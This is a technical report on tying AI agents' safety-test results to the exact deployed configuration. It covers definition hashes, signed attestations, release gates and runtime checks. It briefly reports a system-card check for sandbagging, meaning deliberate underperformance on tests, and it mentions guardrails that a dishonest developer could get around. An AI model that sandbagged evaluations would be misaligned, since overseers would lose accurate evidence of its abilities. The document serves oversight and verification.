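Disclosure lets readers discount a result, but the released version is still untested. Disclosure also helps more with prompts than with closed models, because anyone can compare two published prompts and find the changed line. With a closed model, an outsider has to rely on the developer's description or compare the versions' behaviour, which takes many runs.

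Even with the same model and prompt, the tested and released agents can differ in their scaffold or in how they connect to the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold altered the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On another agent benchmark, the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between scores obtained through its own API and through a widely used standard one. In Epoch AI's tests, one hosting service did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so a model performed the same at all three levels. A scorecard that listed "high effort" for that run would have been inaccurate.

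### How system cards identify the tested model

In the 2025 system card, Anthropic states that the results come from the final, deployed model unless it specifies otherwise. This makes exceptions such as the early snapshot Apollo tested easy to spot. The card accompanied the release of both Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, but most of the alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and sabotage, covered only Opus 4.

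Anthropic deliberately tested several snapshots of the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons. The snapshots came from different stages of training and included the final release candidates and some versions without the usual safety training. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so Anthropic compiled all their scores into one report and gave it to the people who decided on the level of protection.

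This is a cautious use of results from versions that Anthropic did not release. If an earlier snapshot was more dangerous than the final model, the company might apply more protection than it needed. The method could still miss an ability that none of the tests revealed, although testing the release candidates reduces that risk. It would not support a claim that the released model behaves well, because good behaviour in one snapshot is weak evidence of good behaviour in the next.

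The deployed service can also include safeguards outside the model. On requests that clearly broke its rules, Anthropic measured a harmless response rate of 98.43% for Claude Opus 4 alone and 98.76% with the additional protections it planned to use. The overall difference was about as large as the margins of error, but the protections blocked every harmful response when Anthropic repeated the biology-related requests with them on. Readers need the figure with protections to know how the public service behaves, and the figure without them to study the model itself.

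Pooling results from different snapshots makes it harder to tell how each one behaved. Zvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage from that model's system card about a check for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse on a test. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from a mixture that included two partially trained snapshots and the final one. Such a check can reveal whether sandbagging occurred anywhere in the mixture, but a single overall rate would not describe the final model. Suppose the final snapshot supplied 250 of the transcripts and reviewers found 10 suspicious cases in total. The final snapshot's rate could then be anything from 0% to 4%.

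Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) opens by describing its results as coming from pre-deployment evaluations run on Opus 4.8. A product name alone does not identify the snapshot tested, since Anthropic used the name Claude Opus 4 for both the early version that Apollo examined and the released model. Readers also need an identifier for the exact snapshot to match a result to the deployed model.

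## How to compute a hash of an agent definition

A snapshot identifier shows which model a laboratory tested, but an agent also has prompts, tools, permissions and code. A definition hash gives all of these one identifier. It is the digest of a complete agent definition written in a standard form, so two teams that hash the same agent should get the same 64 characters. Running SHA-256 on a configuration file is not enough, because the file usually omits part of the agent and refers to other parts by names that can later point to something else.

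### Finding the exact versions

The first step is to list everything the deployer specifies. For the invented booking agent, the list has eight entries: the model, the system prompt, the tools, the permissions, the sampling settings (which control how randomly the model picks its words and how long its answers can be), the index of policy documents, the guardrails (filters that check the model's inputs and outputs) and the scaffold code. The list should include missing components, marked "none". The hotel chain has no guardrails, and marking them "none" means that adding one later will show up as a change.

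Next, the program that computes the hash must replace every movable name with the exact version it points to. Suppose the hotel's configuration file specifies the provider's "latest" model, the prompt labelled "production" and any version of a booking library from 2.0 upwards. The program looks up each one and records the exact version, such as a dated model snapshot, prompt version 12 and library version 2.3.1.

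Developers often keep exact versions in a lock file. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, comes with one for its models. It also comes with manifests, structured records of what went into each run, including any uncommitted code changes. Without a list of those changes, a commit number could point to code that differs from the code that ran.

It helps to record both the model name requested and the exact version used. The record format in *Agentic process evidence* has a field for each. In its example, a request for Claude Opus 4.8 resolves to a snapshot dated 1 July 2026. Only the snapshot belongs in the hash, and the released agent must request that same snapshot. If it still requests "latest", the model can change after the program computes the hash.

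Some providers do not reveal an exact model version. For these, *Actions with Receipts* (2026), which proposes records for auditing agents, stores the provider's version string and the endpoint date. The date is useful in a test record, but including it in a definition hash would give an unchanged agent a new identifier every day. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write an engineering program at high reasoning effort. The interface did not confirm which model had answered or let them enforce the effort setting, so they state that the run is not evidence of performance at any particular setting.

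A definition should mark such values as unresolved instead of presenting them as facts. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes an inventory tool that labels each attribute of an AI system as declared, inferred or unresolved.

Prompt templates need similar treatment. A template is text with gaps, such as "Free cancellation ends {hours} hours before arrival." If the number is stored in a separate settings file, someone can change it from 24 to 72 without editing the template, and the agent will tell guests something different. The program should fill in every value the deployer chooses. It should leave gaps for values that vary between conversations, such as the guest's name, because otherwise every guest would have a different agent definition.

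*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends also hashing the chat template, the format that combines the messages of a conversation into one text for the model. A formatting change can alter how the software splits that text into tokens, the units a model processes, and so change the model's behaviour. The advice mainly concerns organisations that run their own models, since a hosted service normally applies the template itself.

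### Writing the definition in one form

Two files can describe the same settings and still have different digests:

```
{"temperature": 0.20, "max_tokens": 800}
{"max_tokens":800,"temperature":0.2}
```

A canonical form is a set of rules that leaves only one way to write any given content. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines one for JSON, the text format used in this example. Its rules remove the spaces between elements, sort the field names at every level, write each number in one fixed way and encode the result in UTF-8, a common text encoding. Under these rules, both lines above become the second one. *RFC 8785* is not an official internet standard, but several open-source programs implement it.

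The rules don't change text inside quotation marks, so an extra line break in a prompt still changes the digest. They also keep lists in their original order, so reordering the tools changes the digest too. This matters because the model may see the tools in that order.

Text that looks identical on screen can still have different digests. For example, the "é" in "café" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The format also rounds very long numbers, so two definitions that differ only in a long account number could have the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text.

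### Hashing each component and then the list

The simplest method is to hash the whole canonical text at once. If the resulting flat hash changes, the hotel knows that something is different but not what. It is better to hash each component separately and then hash the list of digests:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*c*ᵢ)

*R* = *H*(list of all component names with their digests *h*ᵢ)

Here *H* is SHA-256, *c*ᵢ is the canonical text of component *i*, and *R* is the definition hash. This structure is a hash tree. A change to any component changes its digest, which changes the list and therefore *R*. If two agents have the same *R*, all their components match; otherwise, comparing their short lists of digests shows which components differ.

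The table applies the method to the booking agent before and after someone shortened its prompt. The digests are placeholders, and real ones would have 64 characters.

| Component | Resolved content | Tested agent (placeholder) | Agent after the edit (placeholder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated snapshot | MODEL-1 | MODEL-1 |
| System prompt | Version 12, then version 13 | PROMPT-1 | **PROMPT-2** |
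| Tools | Search, reserve, cancel: descriptions and schemas | TOOLS-1 | TOOLS-1 |
| Permissions | All three tools run without staff approval | PERM-1 | PERM-1 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, at most 800 tokens | SAMPLE-1 | SAMPLE-1 |
| Retrieval index | Cancellation policy documents | INDEX-1 | INDEX-1 |
| Guardrails | None | GUARD-1 | GUARD-1 |
| Scaffold code | Loop, retries, library versions | CODE-1 | CODE-1 |
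| **Definition hash** | The list above | **ROOT-1** | **ROOT-2** |

Seven of the eight component digests match, so the change must be in the prompt. With a flat hash, the staff would see only that ROOT-1 and ROOT-2 differ, and would have to search the whole definition for the change. The staff can't tell from the digests which words changed, so the hotel chain also needs to keep the contents of each version. They can then compare prompts 12 and 13 and see that the line requiring the guest's confirmation is missing from prompt 13.

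A tree can have more levels. If each tool has its own digest, an edit to the cancellation tool leaves the digests of the other two tools unchanged.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* used a two-level version of this layout. Before the model wrote anything, the researchers recorded 61 digests of items such as the specifications and the evaluation program, and computed a digest of the whole list. All 61 still matched after the run. The researchers had not kept a separate machine-readable output of that check, so their only evidence for it was a line in a report. They hashed everything again on 2 October 2026 and got the same result.

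Separate digests also help if a supplier wants to keep its prompt secret. The supplier can give the hotel chain the prompt's digest, and the chain can notice a change without reading the text. A digest hides only content that is hard to guess. Anyone can recover a temperature setting, for example, by hashing every plausible value and seeing which digest matches.

### What belongs in the definition

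A component belongs in the definition if the deployer controls it and changing it could alter what the agent does. The model snapshot and the system prompt qualify. The tools' descriptions and schemas (a schema lists the inputs that a tool accepts) also qualify, because the model reads them to decide when and how to use a tool. Changing the description of the hotel's cancellation tool from "Cancel a reservation that the guest has confirmed" to "Cancel a reservation" could have a similar effect to shortening the prompt.

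Permissions and guardrails may change the consequences of the model's output even when the output stays the same. If the agent requests a cancellation by mistake, the guest loses the room if the tool runs automatically, but not if a member of staff rejects the request. Sampling settings and reasoning effort affect the output itself. The retrieval index affects the information the agent has about the hotel's policies.

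It is worth including the scaffold in the hash, even though it is often large and changes frequently, because the same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning, whereas the standard harness keeps only the notes that the model carries forward. The adapter result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

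Reasoning effort does not explain the gap between the 99.9% and 62.7% scores. The first came from high effort and the second from maximum effort, but Astra still scored 98.6% in the adapter at maximum effort. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". A hash that covered the model and its settings but not the harness would be identical for the agents that scored 62.7% and 98.6%.

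Readers mixed up results from the two harnesses. TNW reports that many people, and its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness. Sol also does better with a different harness. OpenAI reports that Sol solved all six levels of one game with the company's harness, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

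Scaffolds had much smaller average effects on safety scores in Gringras's study, so many scaffold changes probably matter little for safety. But a deployer can't tell in advance which ones matter, and an agent that becomes far better at pursuing a goal may also become better at pursuing a harmful one.

The scaffold component should cover more than the organisation's own code. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) point out in *Rollout Cards* that library versions, default settings and the model's numerical precision can change an agent's behaviour before another group repeats a test. A deployer can record the library versions in a lock file and hash that file with the code. For a hosted model, the numerical precision may have to remain unresolved.

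The software that runs and grades the tests belongs in the test record and should be left out of the agent definition, because users do not receive it. If the definition included the grading code, a new grader would change the hash even though the agent had not changed.

### Too narrow or too broad

A hash that covers too little can match even when the agent has changed. If the hotel chain hashed only the model name and the prompt, a developer could remove staff approval from a payment tool and the hash would stay the same. The match would then make the old results look more trustworthy than they are.

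A hash that covers too much raises false alarms. Suppose the booking agent shares a code repository with the hotel's website, and developers make 100 changes a week, only one of which affects the agent. A hash of the whole repository would change 100 times, and 99 of the warnings would be false. Staff would soon start dismissing all of them, including the real one. AWS warns of a similar problem with requiring human sign-off for every change.

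It is usually safer to start with too many components in the definition and remove those that clearly cannot matter. False alarms are annoying, but people notice them and can trace their cause, whereas a change to a component missing from the definition raises no alarm. The hash tree also makes a broad definition easier to manage, because warnings about the scaffold and warnings about permissions can go to different people and lead to different checks.

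Many false alarms come from details that have no effect on the agent. If the hotel chain rebuilds its policy index every night and the index file contains the build time, the file's digest changes daily even when the policies are the same. Hashing the documents and indexing settings instead avoids this. The hash can also leave out the agent owner's name, the last edit date and comments meant only for developers. Anything else the chain wants to ignore should appear in a written exemption, as Mukhopadhyay and Nalla propose for formatting changes.

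### Manifests for shared agents and test runs

*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype registry where developers publish agents. Each agent has a manifest that lists its capabilities, inputs and outputs, connection details, permissions and dependencies. The registry checks the manifest, converts it to a canonical form and stores it under its digest. Anyone who downloads the manifest can recompute the digest. If a user asks for a range of versions, the registry returns one exact version.

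AgentHub keeps search indexes and summaries of test evidence outside the hashed manifest, so the registry can update them without giving the agent a new identity. Each evidence record names the agent version and manifest digest it applies to, a link the hotel's scorecard lacks. The record also gives the test method, the settings and the digests of the outputs.

However, the digest covers only what is in the manifest. An example from Pautsch and colleagues links to a file of tool descriptions. Unless the manifest also contains that file's digest, someone can edit the descriptions without changing the manifest. The prototype's evaluation tested only how well the system recommended agents, using 24 queries and eight agents, so it doesn't address such problems.

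A run manifest describes one test run, so it includes details that change each time. The manifests in *Actions with Receipts* contain the digests of the prompt and the tool schemas, the model's settings and the retry policy, but also the random seed and the start and end times. A checking program confirms that every listed file exists and has the stated digest. Two runs of the same agent will have different manifests, so the digest of a run manifest cannot serve as a definition hash. The manifest should include the definition hash as an entry.

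Even a thorough manifest doesn't guarantee that a second run will give the same output. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models*, an exact replay may also require information such as the order in which the server grouped requests and the contents of its cache.

### Checksums in access tokens

*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposes using an agent's hash as part of its credentials. Applications commonly use access tokens, short pieces of data that prove they have permission to use a service. An ordinary token does not show whether someone has changed the agent's prompt. In Goswami's design, an authorisation server stores a SHA-256 hash of each agent's prompt, tools and settings. Before the agent acts, client-side software recomputes the hash, and the server issues a token only if the result matches the latest registered version.

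With this system, shortening the prompt would have cut the hotel's agent off from the booking system until someone registered the new version. But registration does not require a safety test, and a release pipeline can do it automatically, so the new checksum would identify the edited agent without showing that anyone had tested it.

*Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), the detailed specification, is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft expires in December 2026. Its checksum would cover too little of an agent to match test results to agents. The settings, which include the model's name, are optional, so an agent registered without them could switch models and keep its checksum. By default, the checksum also leaves out the tools' code, so that developers can change that code without registering the agent again.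 If a code change made the hotel's cancellation tool cancel every room in a group booking, the checksum would stay the same. A stricter option includes the tools' code.

The draft's sample code also removes blank lines and indentation from the prompt before hashing it. This prevents false alarms, but the model may still receive the original layout. If indentation shows that "cancel without asking" applies only to duplicate bookings, an edit that removes the indentation could change the instruction's meaning without changing the hash.

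The checksum is also too broad in one respect, because it includes the agent's ID. An identical test copy with its own ID therefore has a different checksum. The draft also includes a rule that the server rejects any checksum already in the registry. If the server keeps old registrations, which the draft allows, this rule, read literally, would stop the hotel chain from restoring its tested prompt.

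A canonical form is easy to get wrong, and the specification's own text and sample code disagree. The text requires RFC 8785, but the sample code uses a Python function that writes a temperature of zero as "0.0" instead of "0" and adds spaces between elements. The sample code also uses different field names. A client that followed the text and a server that followed the sample code would compute different checksums for the same agent. Since Goswami uses a flat hash and the client sends only the checksum, the server could not tell whether the prompt, the tools or the settings caused the mismatch. Developers can catch such errors early by running the client and the server on a shared set of examples.

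### Tool descriptions from outside servers

Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends it a list of tools with their descriptions and schemas. This list may not be in the deployer's own files, and whoever runs the server can change it at any time.

The deployer can pin the tool descriptions by saving the tool list at the time of the safety tests, adding a digest of each tool's description and schema to the agent definition, and comparing the digests whenever the agent connects. In tianpan.co's example, a calendar team renamed "attendee_emails" to "invitees". This comparison would have revealed the change the next time the agent connected.

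Koch mentions a more elaborate proposal, Verifiable Manifest Signing for MCP. It adds signatures, a public log and a check that the list of tools is recent, and it blocks the tools if verification fails.

Pinning covers only the text the server sends. A tool's code can change while its description stays the same, and the deployer usually can't hash code on someone else's server. The definition can record a version number if the server provides one, and should otherwise list the tool's code as unresolved.

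## How a gate checks that a scorecard belongs to the agent

A definition hash identifies an agent, but the hotel chain also needs a reliable link between that hash and the 200 cancellation trials. The testers can create this link by writing the hash into the test record and signing the record. Before each release, the deployment gate computes the hash of the agent about to go live and looks for a signed record with the same hash.

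### From a test result to an attestation

The software industry already uses signed records of this kind to show where a program came from and which checks it passed. A common format comes from in-toto, an open framework for such records. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, an attestation has a subject, which gives the digest of the item it applies to, and a predicate, which holds the content of the statement. A simplified version for the hotel's cancellation test might look like this, again with placeholders for the digests:

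```
subject
  digest:        ROOT-1
predicate type:  safety test result
predicate
  components:    MODEL-1, PROMPT-1, TOOLS-1, PERM-1,
                 SAMPLE-1, INDEX-1, GUARD-1, CODE-1
  test suite:    SUITE-1
  grader:        GRADER-1
  result:        0 unconfirmed cancellations in 200 trials
  limit:         upper bound of 95% interval at most 2%
  status:        pass
  date:          1 September 2026
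signature:       hotel test team
```

The signature covers everything above it, including the agent's digest.

Only the digest determines which agent the record applies to. The subject can also include a name such as "booking agent", but a matching name is not enough. Under the specification, a subject may have digests from several hash functions, and a match on any one of them counts. The gate should therefore accept only secure functions such as SHA-256 and ignore SHA-1.

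in-toto also offers ready-made predicates for common uses. The one for test results has fields for the overall result, the configuration and the tests that passed, failed or produced warnings. A safety scorecard needs more detail, because a reader cannot judge a "pass" without the number of trials, the limit and the grader.

Developers often combine in-toto with two other projects, SLSA and Sigstore. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well an organisation protects its build process and defines a record of who built a program, with which instructions and from which components. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that Sigstore simplifies signing by using short-lived keys tied to the signer's existing account, and that it enters the signatures in a public log. The hotel's testers would not have to guard a private key for years, and if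 someone later swapped an unfavourable result for a better one, the original entry would still be in the log. *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating machine-learning files, uses this combination. It puts an in-toto statement in a signed envelope and supplies the certificates that a recipient needs to check it.

Koch warns against automatically treating such records as proof that a system is safe or meets its requirements. A signed build record is good evidence of how the software was built. The hotel's attestation shows that the test team reported 0 failures for ROOT-1, but its value as safety evidence depends on the quality of the trials.

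### Six conditions for valid evidence

A genuine, correctly signed result can still be the wrong one for a particular release. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla therefore set out six conditions that a record must meet before a gate relies on it. They start from a written release policy with an entry for each test, called the test's contract. The contract lists the declared dependencies, the maximum age of a result and the keys that may sign it. A proposed release, or candidate, comes with the digests of its components, a description of its deployment context (intended use, setting and risk tier) and the digest of the policy the team built it under.

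A record for a test is valid for a candidate if:

1. The signature verifies under a key that the policy authorises for this test.
2. The record contains the digest of the test's current contract.
3. The record contains the digest of the candidate's deployment context.
4. The record has the same list of dependencies as the contract, and every recorded digest equals the candidate's digest for that component.
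5. The result is no older than the contract allows.
6. The test's status is "pass".

Condition 4 detects evidence drift. Condition 2 refers to the contract for a single test so that editing one contract does not invalidate the results of other tests.

The admission rule then has two parts. The team must have built the candidate under the policy now in force, and the gate must have a valid record for every test that the policy requires at the candidate's risk tier. In pseudocode:

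```
function gate(candidate, records, policy, now):
    if candidate.policy_digest != digest(policy):
        return HOLD
    for each test k in policy.required(candidate.risk_tier):
        c = policy.contract(k)
        find a record q for k such that
            q.signature verifies under a key in c.signers
            q.contract_digest == digest(c)
            q.context_digest  == digest(candidate.context)
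            q.dependencies    == c.dependencies
            for each d in c.dependencies:
                q.digest(d) == candidate.digest(d)
            now <= q.time + c.max_age
            q.status == PASS
        if there is no such record:
            return HOLD
    return RELEASE
```

The gate should compute the candidate's digests itself from the files it is about to release. If it accepts digests from the developers, they can submit the old ones by mistake.

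Suppose the hotel chain had this gate when someone shortened the booking agent's prompt. Its policy requires the cancellation test and lists all eight components as dependencies, because any of them might affect cancellations. The candidate has the right policy digest, so the gate next checks the record of the original trials. The test team's signature is valid, the contract and the context have not changed, and the record is a week old, within the 90-day limit. Seven of the eight component digests match, but the record contains PROMPT-1 and the candidate contains PROMPT-2, so the gate returns HOLD.

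The developers can now restore the old prompt or run 200 new trials with the shorter one. To pass condition 6, the new trials must include no unconfirmed cancellations. Even one would raise the upper bound of the 95% interval to about 2.8%, above the hotel's 2% limit.

### Why the gate ignores the test plan

Many pipelines save money by repeating only some tests after a change. A program called a planner selects the tests, and it can omit necessary ones. If the hotel's planner classified the shorter prompt as a change of style, it might schedule only a test of the agent's tone, which the agent would pass. A gate that only checked whether all scheduled tests had passed would then release the agent, although nobody had repeated the cancellation trials.

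Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate never uses the planner's output. It derives the required tests from the policy and checks for a valid record of each, so it would still find that the only cancellation result belonged to PROMPT-1. A faulty planner can therefore cause unnecessary tests or delay a release, but it cannot get a candidate released without a valid record for every required test. This guarantee has a one-step proof, which assumes that nobody has tampered with the gate's code or the policy.

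A team could also avoid tests by describing its system as less risky than it is. The prototype's policy therefore requires a risk classification check with its own signed record. That record contains the digest of the deployment context, and the context includes the risk tier. If the team later lowers the tier, the context's digest changes and the classification record no longer matches.

### Three gates compared

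Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared their gate with two weaker designs that resemble common practice. One releases a candidate if it has passed every test the planner scheduled. The other, a signature-only gate, checks that each required test has a signed, passing record and that the candidate has the current policy digest. It does not check who signed a record, or which context and component versions the record describes.

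The researchers ran all three gates on 12 scenarios, under a policy with nine tests. Every gate correctly released two legitimate candidates and held one that had failed a test. The table shows the other nine scenarios, in which a gate should hold the candidate.

| What went wrong | Planner-trusting gate | Signature-only gate | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner left out a fairness test after the dataset changed | Released | Released | Held |
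| A team reused results from a different deployment | Released | Released | Held |
| Someone changed a failed privacy result to a pass after signing | Released | Held | Held |
| The model team signed its own robustness result | Released | Released | Held |
| A result had passed its maximum age | Held | Released | Held |
| The policy changed before the release | Released | Held | Held |
| A team submitted a tier-3 system as tier 1 | Released | Released | Held |
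| Nobody ran a required test | Released | Held | Held |
| An input missing from the declared dependencies changed | Released | Released | Released |
| **Total held** | **1 of 9** | **3 of 9** | **8 of 9** |

The planner-trusting gate held the expired result only because the planner noticed its age and repeated the test, which then failed. The signature-only gate missed the same case because a signature remains valid however old the result is.

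Both weaker gates missed four faults that the full gate caught. When the planner left out the fairness test, the team presented a genuine result from the old dataset, much like the hotel chain presenting its old trials as evidence for the new prompt. The result from another deployment was also genuine, but it had the wrong context digest. The model team had a registered key, so its signature verified, but the policy did not authorise that key for the robustness test. The team that lowered its risk tier failed the check on the classification record.

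These totals are not detection rates for real releases, because the researchers chose the scenarios and each one tests a single kind of fault. They also assumed that nobody had stolen an authorised signer's key and that authorised testers reported what they had measured. The comparison is most useful for showing what protection an organisation loses if its gate leaves out a particular check.

The full gate is fast enough that no check needs to be left out to save time. On a laptop, it took about 42 microseconds per record, mostly to verify the signature. In 95% of runs, it finished within 0.40 milliseconds for nine required tests and within 45 milliseconds for 1,000. With twelve processes in parallel, it could check about 3,580 candidates per second, each with 50 records.

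Planning and hashing take longer. In a test on the histories of public data pipelines, the whole prototype planned, signed and checked 95% of candidates within 44.3 milliseconds, and the slowest took 5.2 seconds. By comparison, running 200 hotel conversations of 30 seconds each, one after another, would take 100 minutes.

The prototype is not yet connected to a release pipeline or a public log. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla say its records would fit the in-toto format, with the component digests as the subject and the measurement, contract digest and context digest in the predicate.

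### Between the check and the release

Even if a gate approves the right agent, the pipeline can release a different one, for example if someone moves the "production" label before the release script looks it up.

Deploying by digest instead of by name fixes this. The gate passes ROOT-1 to the release script, which fetches the components listed under that hash, recomputes their digests and stops if any differ. For a hosted model, whose files the hotel chain cannot hash, the script requests the exact snapshot.

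A digest cannot show whether the organisation still approves a version. If the hotel chain discovered a serious fault in the original agent, ROOT-1 would still match its test record. AgentHub, the registry prototype from Pautsch and colleagues, therefore keeps a separate log of status changes. The registry must not answer a request with a version that the log marks as retired or revoked.

Short-lived approvals also narrow the gap. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a gate for high-risk actions, such as putting software into production. The gate first issues a random identifier for the requested action. Separate services for testing, code review and security scanning then each sign a statement that contains the identifier and an expiry time. The gate allows the action only if it has every required statement and the facts in them satisfy the policy. Nobody can reuse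 the statements for a later release, because that release has a different identifier.

The facts can still change before a statement expires. For anything that can change abruptly, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends a very short expiry time or another check immediately before the action.

Taken literally, the rule that every release gets a new identifier would require new safety trials each time, which Mukhopadhyay and Nalla want to avoid. An organisation could combine the two designs by having the testing service check the stored record against the candidate and sign a new statement that the record is still valid. The digests would then have been compared minutes earlier, even if the trials were weeks old.

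### Checking the agent while it runs

Someone can also edit an agent after a correct release. To detect this, the system that runs the agent has to report the agent's current configuration. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes such a check for agents that send requests to other organisations. The sender's organisation writes the approved model, the tool list and a digest of the system prompt into a signed identity token. The sender's host adds a signed report of the current configuration to each request, and the receiver refuses the request if the report and the token differ. If the hotel's booking system worked this way, it would refuse the first request from the agent with the shorter prompt.

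In a simulation without defences, every attempt to swap an agent's model succeeded because the substitute did the task. Attempts to replace the system prompt failed 27% of the time, when a model refused the altered instructions. With the configuration check on, every attempt of either kind failed, which is unsurprising because the check tests whether two values are equal. The simulation was also simpler than the proposed system, since it compared the values directly, without signed reports, and checked only the first agent that a request reached.

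The token shows what an organisation has approved, so it is only as reliable as that approval. The hotel chain should issue one only after the gate has returned RELEASE. Otherwise the token, like the checksums in Goswami's access tokens, can identify an agent that nobody has tested.

Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their software cannot detect a false report from a compromised host, which could send the approved digests while running something else. This matters little if the hotel chain only wants to catch its own mistakes, since the colleague who shortened the prompt was not trying to hide it. But outsiders who do not trust the chain need stronger evidence.

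### What an outsider can verify

Suppose a travel agency wants proof of the hotel's test results before it lets the agent handle its customers' bookings. The attestation shows who signed the results, but the agency still has to trust the hotel's own testers to report them honestly. A signature from an independent testing firm would be stronger evidence.

If the hotel chain doesn't want to hand over the full record, it can use SLSA's *verification summary* format. A verifier examines the underlying records and signs a short statement containing the digests of the software and the policy, the time, and a result of "passed" or "failed". According to SLSA, customers can then rely on the verifier's decision while the publisher keeps the details of its build process confidential.

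Neither document shows that the agent answering the agency's customers has the digest in the record. An outsider with a copy of the software can compute the digest, but that may not be enough for an openly available model. Publishers sign the original model weights, but many people run a quantised version that someone else has compressed to fit on smaller machines, and its digest is different.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed model files. None recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate a compressed file exactly, partly because the file format has no field for the build environment. Liu and Tsai still recreated seven of eight files from four of the repositories after working out two missing settings. A signature from whoever compressed the model would not solve the problem, because it shows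 who published the file but not whether the file was faithfully made from the signed original.

Outsiders cannot access a hosted agent's files to hash them, so several proposals rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that shields running code and data even from the machine's owner. When a program loads, the hardware computes a digest of it and signs the digest with a key that the owner cannot extract. An outsider can then check the signature and compare the digest with the expected one.

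*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the safety tests inside this hardware. The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted test code and questions, so neither has to show its material to the other. The hardware then signs a statement that ties the result to the digests of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log. When a user later sends a request, the hardware checks the model's digest against the log and signs a statement that links the answer to the tested model and its result, so the user doesn't have to rely on the developer's claims about the test or the deployment.

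This protection was slow and expensive in the prototype, which ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. A full-precision version on a graphics processor, without the protection, produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

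The design also lets a developer test a compressed model and deploy the full one, on the assumption that the results carry over. This option reintroduces evidence drift, because a user who accepts it has verified results for a model other than the one deployed. In the prototype's tests, the two versions gave toxic answers at similar rates, 2.4% and 2.6%, but their accuracy on a knowledge test was 51.4% and 58.9%, partly because the set-ups also allowed different context lengths.

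The audit statement covers a model, so it would not reveal the hotel's prompt edit. Other designs measure more of the agent. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) also measures the prompt template and security settings. An independent verifier then compares the measurement with a manifest that the funding agency signed and published in advance. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) covers the agent's code, models and policy, and saves time by measuring only newly added components.

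In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use hardware to measure only the agent's guardrail, whose code is public, and keep the rest of the agent private. A user can verify that this guardrail was in place when the agent produced a particular answer. In simulated attacks, verification caught all 10 edits to the guardrail's code and all 200 alterations to signed statements or answers. The system increased response times by 34% on average, and the server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times as much as a basic one.

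If the hotel chain moved its confirmation rule from the prompt into such a guardrail, guests could verify that the rule was in force, but not whether the prompt had later changed, because the measurement excludes the prompt. Jin and colleagues also caution against advertising the proof as proof of safety. One content filter they used recognised only 54% of unsafe material, and a dishonest developer can study the public code to find ways around it.

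All these designs require trust in the hardware's maker or the cloud company that operates it. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that the hardware also runs any code it receives, including code written to cause harm. According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), the hardware does not prevent an agent from quietly acquiring new tools, and it is usually unavailable for models that deployers reach through a cloud service. For example, GPT-5.1 ran outside the protected hardware in Jin and colleagues' own experiment.

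For such models, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* suggests replay as an approximation. An outsider sends the recorded inputs to the declared model again and compares the new outputs with the recorded ones. A close match supports the deployer's claim, but a mismatch is hard to interpret because even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same input.

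## What a matching hash cannot show

If the hotel chain computes ROOT-1 for its live agent, it knows that the eight listed components are the same as in the 200 cancellation trials. The match does not show that the list is complete, that the agent will behave the same way, or that the trials were any good.

A digest identifies a file but does not show whether the file works. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines defective compressed model files in public registries, and each file has a valid digest. Similarly, a test record may let engineers replay a test whose result does not apply to the current configuration or is too weak to support a conclusion, as *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* points out.

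Results can also differ when nothing has changed. Suppose the booking agent wrongly cancels a reservation in 0.5% of conversations like those tested. It would complete 200 trials without an error with probability 0.995^200 ≈ 0.37, so an exact copy of the approved agent would fail a repeat of the test about 63% of the time. A matching hash shows that the old result came from the same agent definition, but the agent may still have passed by luck.

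Mukhopadhyay and Nalla prove that reusing old results leads to the same release decision as repeating every test if four conditions hold:

- The declared dependencies include everything that can change a result.
- Every dependency has a digest or a written rule for comparing it.
- Each outcome follows entirely from the declared inputs, or both approaches apply the same statistical rule.
- The gate demands a valid record for every test that the policy requires.

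They conclude that a gate can enforce all of these except the first, which is why even their full gate missed the scenario with an undeclared input.

### Inputs missing from the list

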